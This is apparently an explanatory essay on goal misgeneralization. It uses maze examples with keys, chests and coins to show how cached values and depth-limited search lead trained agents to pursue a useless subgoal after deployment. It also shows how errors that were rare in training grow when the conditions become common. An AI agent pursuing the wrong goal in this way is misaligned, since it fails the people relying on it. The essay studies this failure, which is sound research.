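Some habits are clearly unlike goals. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room, so their behaviour depended on the place. The key-collecting network, by contrast, found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen, so a fixed response to a familiar cue is a poor description of what it learned. A goal selected by habit is a better description, although the experiment can't confirm it.

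### Would high stakes make the agent plan?

Kool and colleagues found that people plan more when more is at stake, which might help them catch the errors that matter most. An agent that has to estimate the stakes from its own cached values, like the one in the hidden large-loss maze, can still miss those errors.

High stakes therefore help get cached values checked if the agent can recognize the stakes without relying on those values, for example from a warning label or a person asking it to be careful. A sign that something is unusually valuable or dangerous would be enough, even if the agent didn't yet know what to do about it.

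Recognising the stakes may not be enough if the situation is stressful. De Wit et al. cite an experiment in which stress made people worse at adjusting to a loss of value. The evidence on stress is mixed, however. Pool et al. and Gera et al. reported more habit-like behaviour in people with higher stress, but Vázquez-Millán et al. could not reproduce this.

### Does rarity limit the harm?

An error that happens in one episode out of 100 does little damage on average. In the hidden large-loss maze, the agent loses 30 each time the chest is open, which averages 0.30 per episode. But in a building where 90% of chests are open, an agent with the same cached values would lose an average of 27 per episode.

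Training can leave such an error in place because the error was rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent scores 1 in 99% of its training mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. A training process that stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average could stop with this agent. If 90% of the mazes it faces after training are the kind it fails, its average falls to 0.10.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this. If the share of unusual situations in training is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, at least one acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal after deployment. Training may well find a better acceptable policy, so the theorem shows only that this failure is possible. The experiments with keys and chests show that it does happen in at least some cases.

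An agent that keeps learning may recover once the rare state becomes common, but only from losses it can observe. A network with fixed weights won't recover until somebody retrains it.

### When a search ends in cached values

Once something triggers planning, the perfect planner in the maze will fix the error. A planner that stops early and relies on cached values for the rest may not, because if the useless means has a high cached value at the point where the search stops, the planner will still choose it.

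Suppose somebody has emptied the chest and the agent's model already includes this. The agent can pick up the key, walk to the chest and open it, which takes three steps. Or it can walk to a coin worth 3 and pick it up, which takes two. It searches two steps ahead and adds the cached value of the state it would then be in:

Q₂ = r₁ + r₂ + V(s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two steps, and V(s₂) is the cached value of the state where the search ends. Standing at the chest with a key has always led to a reward of 10, so its cached value is 10.

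| Option | First step | Second step | Cached value at the end | Result of the search | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for the key | −1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Go for the coin | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent goes for the key and ends up with −1 when it could have had 3. Its model contains the fact that would have changed its choice, but the search stops one step before reaching it, so the error in the cached value passes into the plan. Discounting later rewards by 10% per step would hardly help, because the cached 10 would still contribute 8.1. With a third step, the search would replace the 10 with the true reward of 0, and the agent would choose the coin.

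A search that stops early can also make the agent less likely to plan in future. Here the plan recommends the key, as the cached values already did, so the agent records a gain of 0 and a penalty of 0.2. It learns that planning is not worth the effort in the kind of situation where it most needed a longer plan.

An agent that is learning can still correct the cached value from experience. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first useless trip lowers the value of standing at the chest to 5, and the key is still valued above the coin, at 4 against 3. The second trip lowers it to 2.5, and the agent switches to the coin, having lost 8 in total. If the chest is empty only rarely, and the agent can't tell those occasions from ordinary ones, the value will recover in between, as it did in the visible large-loss maze.

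People seem to plan part of the way and rely on cached values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found this in a three-step task, in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. They also found that people planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure. The same person could therefore catch an error when they have time and miss it when they are in a hurry, even though they plan both times.

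This complicates the test of forcing an agent to plan. If the agent still goes for the key after a two-step search, it may look as if it values keys for themselves. The experimenter has to make sure the search reaches the reward, and the computation required grows quickly as the search gets longer. This is even harder to check in a language model, because the length of its reasoning doesn't show whether it reconsidered what the goal is for.

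A search can also fail because it leaves out the best option. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, propose that people first think of options that have generally been valuable, then evaluate them in their current situation. If the coin has rarely been worth picking up, it may not come to mind. A three-step search would then correctly show that fetching the key yields −1, and the agent would stay where it is and get 0, without considering the option that yields 3.
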